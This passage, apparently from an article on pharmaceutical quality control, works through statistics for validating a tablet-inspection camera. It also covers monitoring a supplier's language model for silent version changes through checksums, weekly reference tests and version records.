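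Requalification with another 299 defective tablets would reject the lucky camera 99% of the time, but a test this strict would also reject many good cameras. With routine monitoring, if 1% of tablets are defective, the laboratory would have to inspect roughly 300,000 tablets that the camera had accepted to have an 80% chance of detecting that its miss rate is 1.5% rather than 1%. Putting about 3,000 known defective tablets on the belt would give the same chance of detection, which is a strong practical argument for the challenge sets that Klimas recommends.

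The language model causes the deepest disagreement, because the supplier may replace the model that engineers tested while keeping its name. The draft Annex 22 bars such models from critical uses, but a factory could use one to suggest grades for minor faults. If the model runs on the factory's own computers, engineers can detect any altered parameter by comparing the file's checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, with that of the tested version. If it runs in the cloud, they can examine only its answers, which may vary even when nothing has changed.

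Suppose the factory runs the model on 200 reference reports every week and raises an alarm if the model gets 15 or more wrong. If each answer independently has a 4% chance of being wrong, a false alarm will occur about once in 64 weeks. If a silent update doubles the error rate to 8%, each weekly check has a 64% chance of detecting it. An update that leaves the error rate the same but moves the errors to more serious faults would not make an alarm more likely.

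Pooling the results would make detection even harder. If the factory adds 500 answers from the new version to 10,000 from the old one, the combined error rate rises only from 4% to 4.2%. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 guards against this by requiring manufacturers to record which version of a component each indicator's data came from. But a factory can't do that if the supplier doesn't announce new versions. EMA has asked its experts how manufacturers that use AI from a cloud supplier could keep track of changes and still carry out independent audits. A contract that fixes the version and requires notice of any change would help. Without one, the factory's records would still list the model as validated during the weeks when nobody had tested the version in use.
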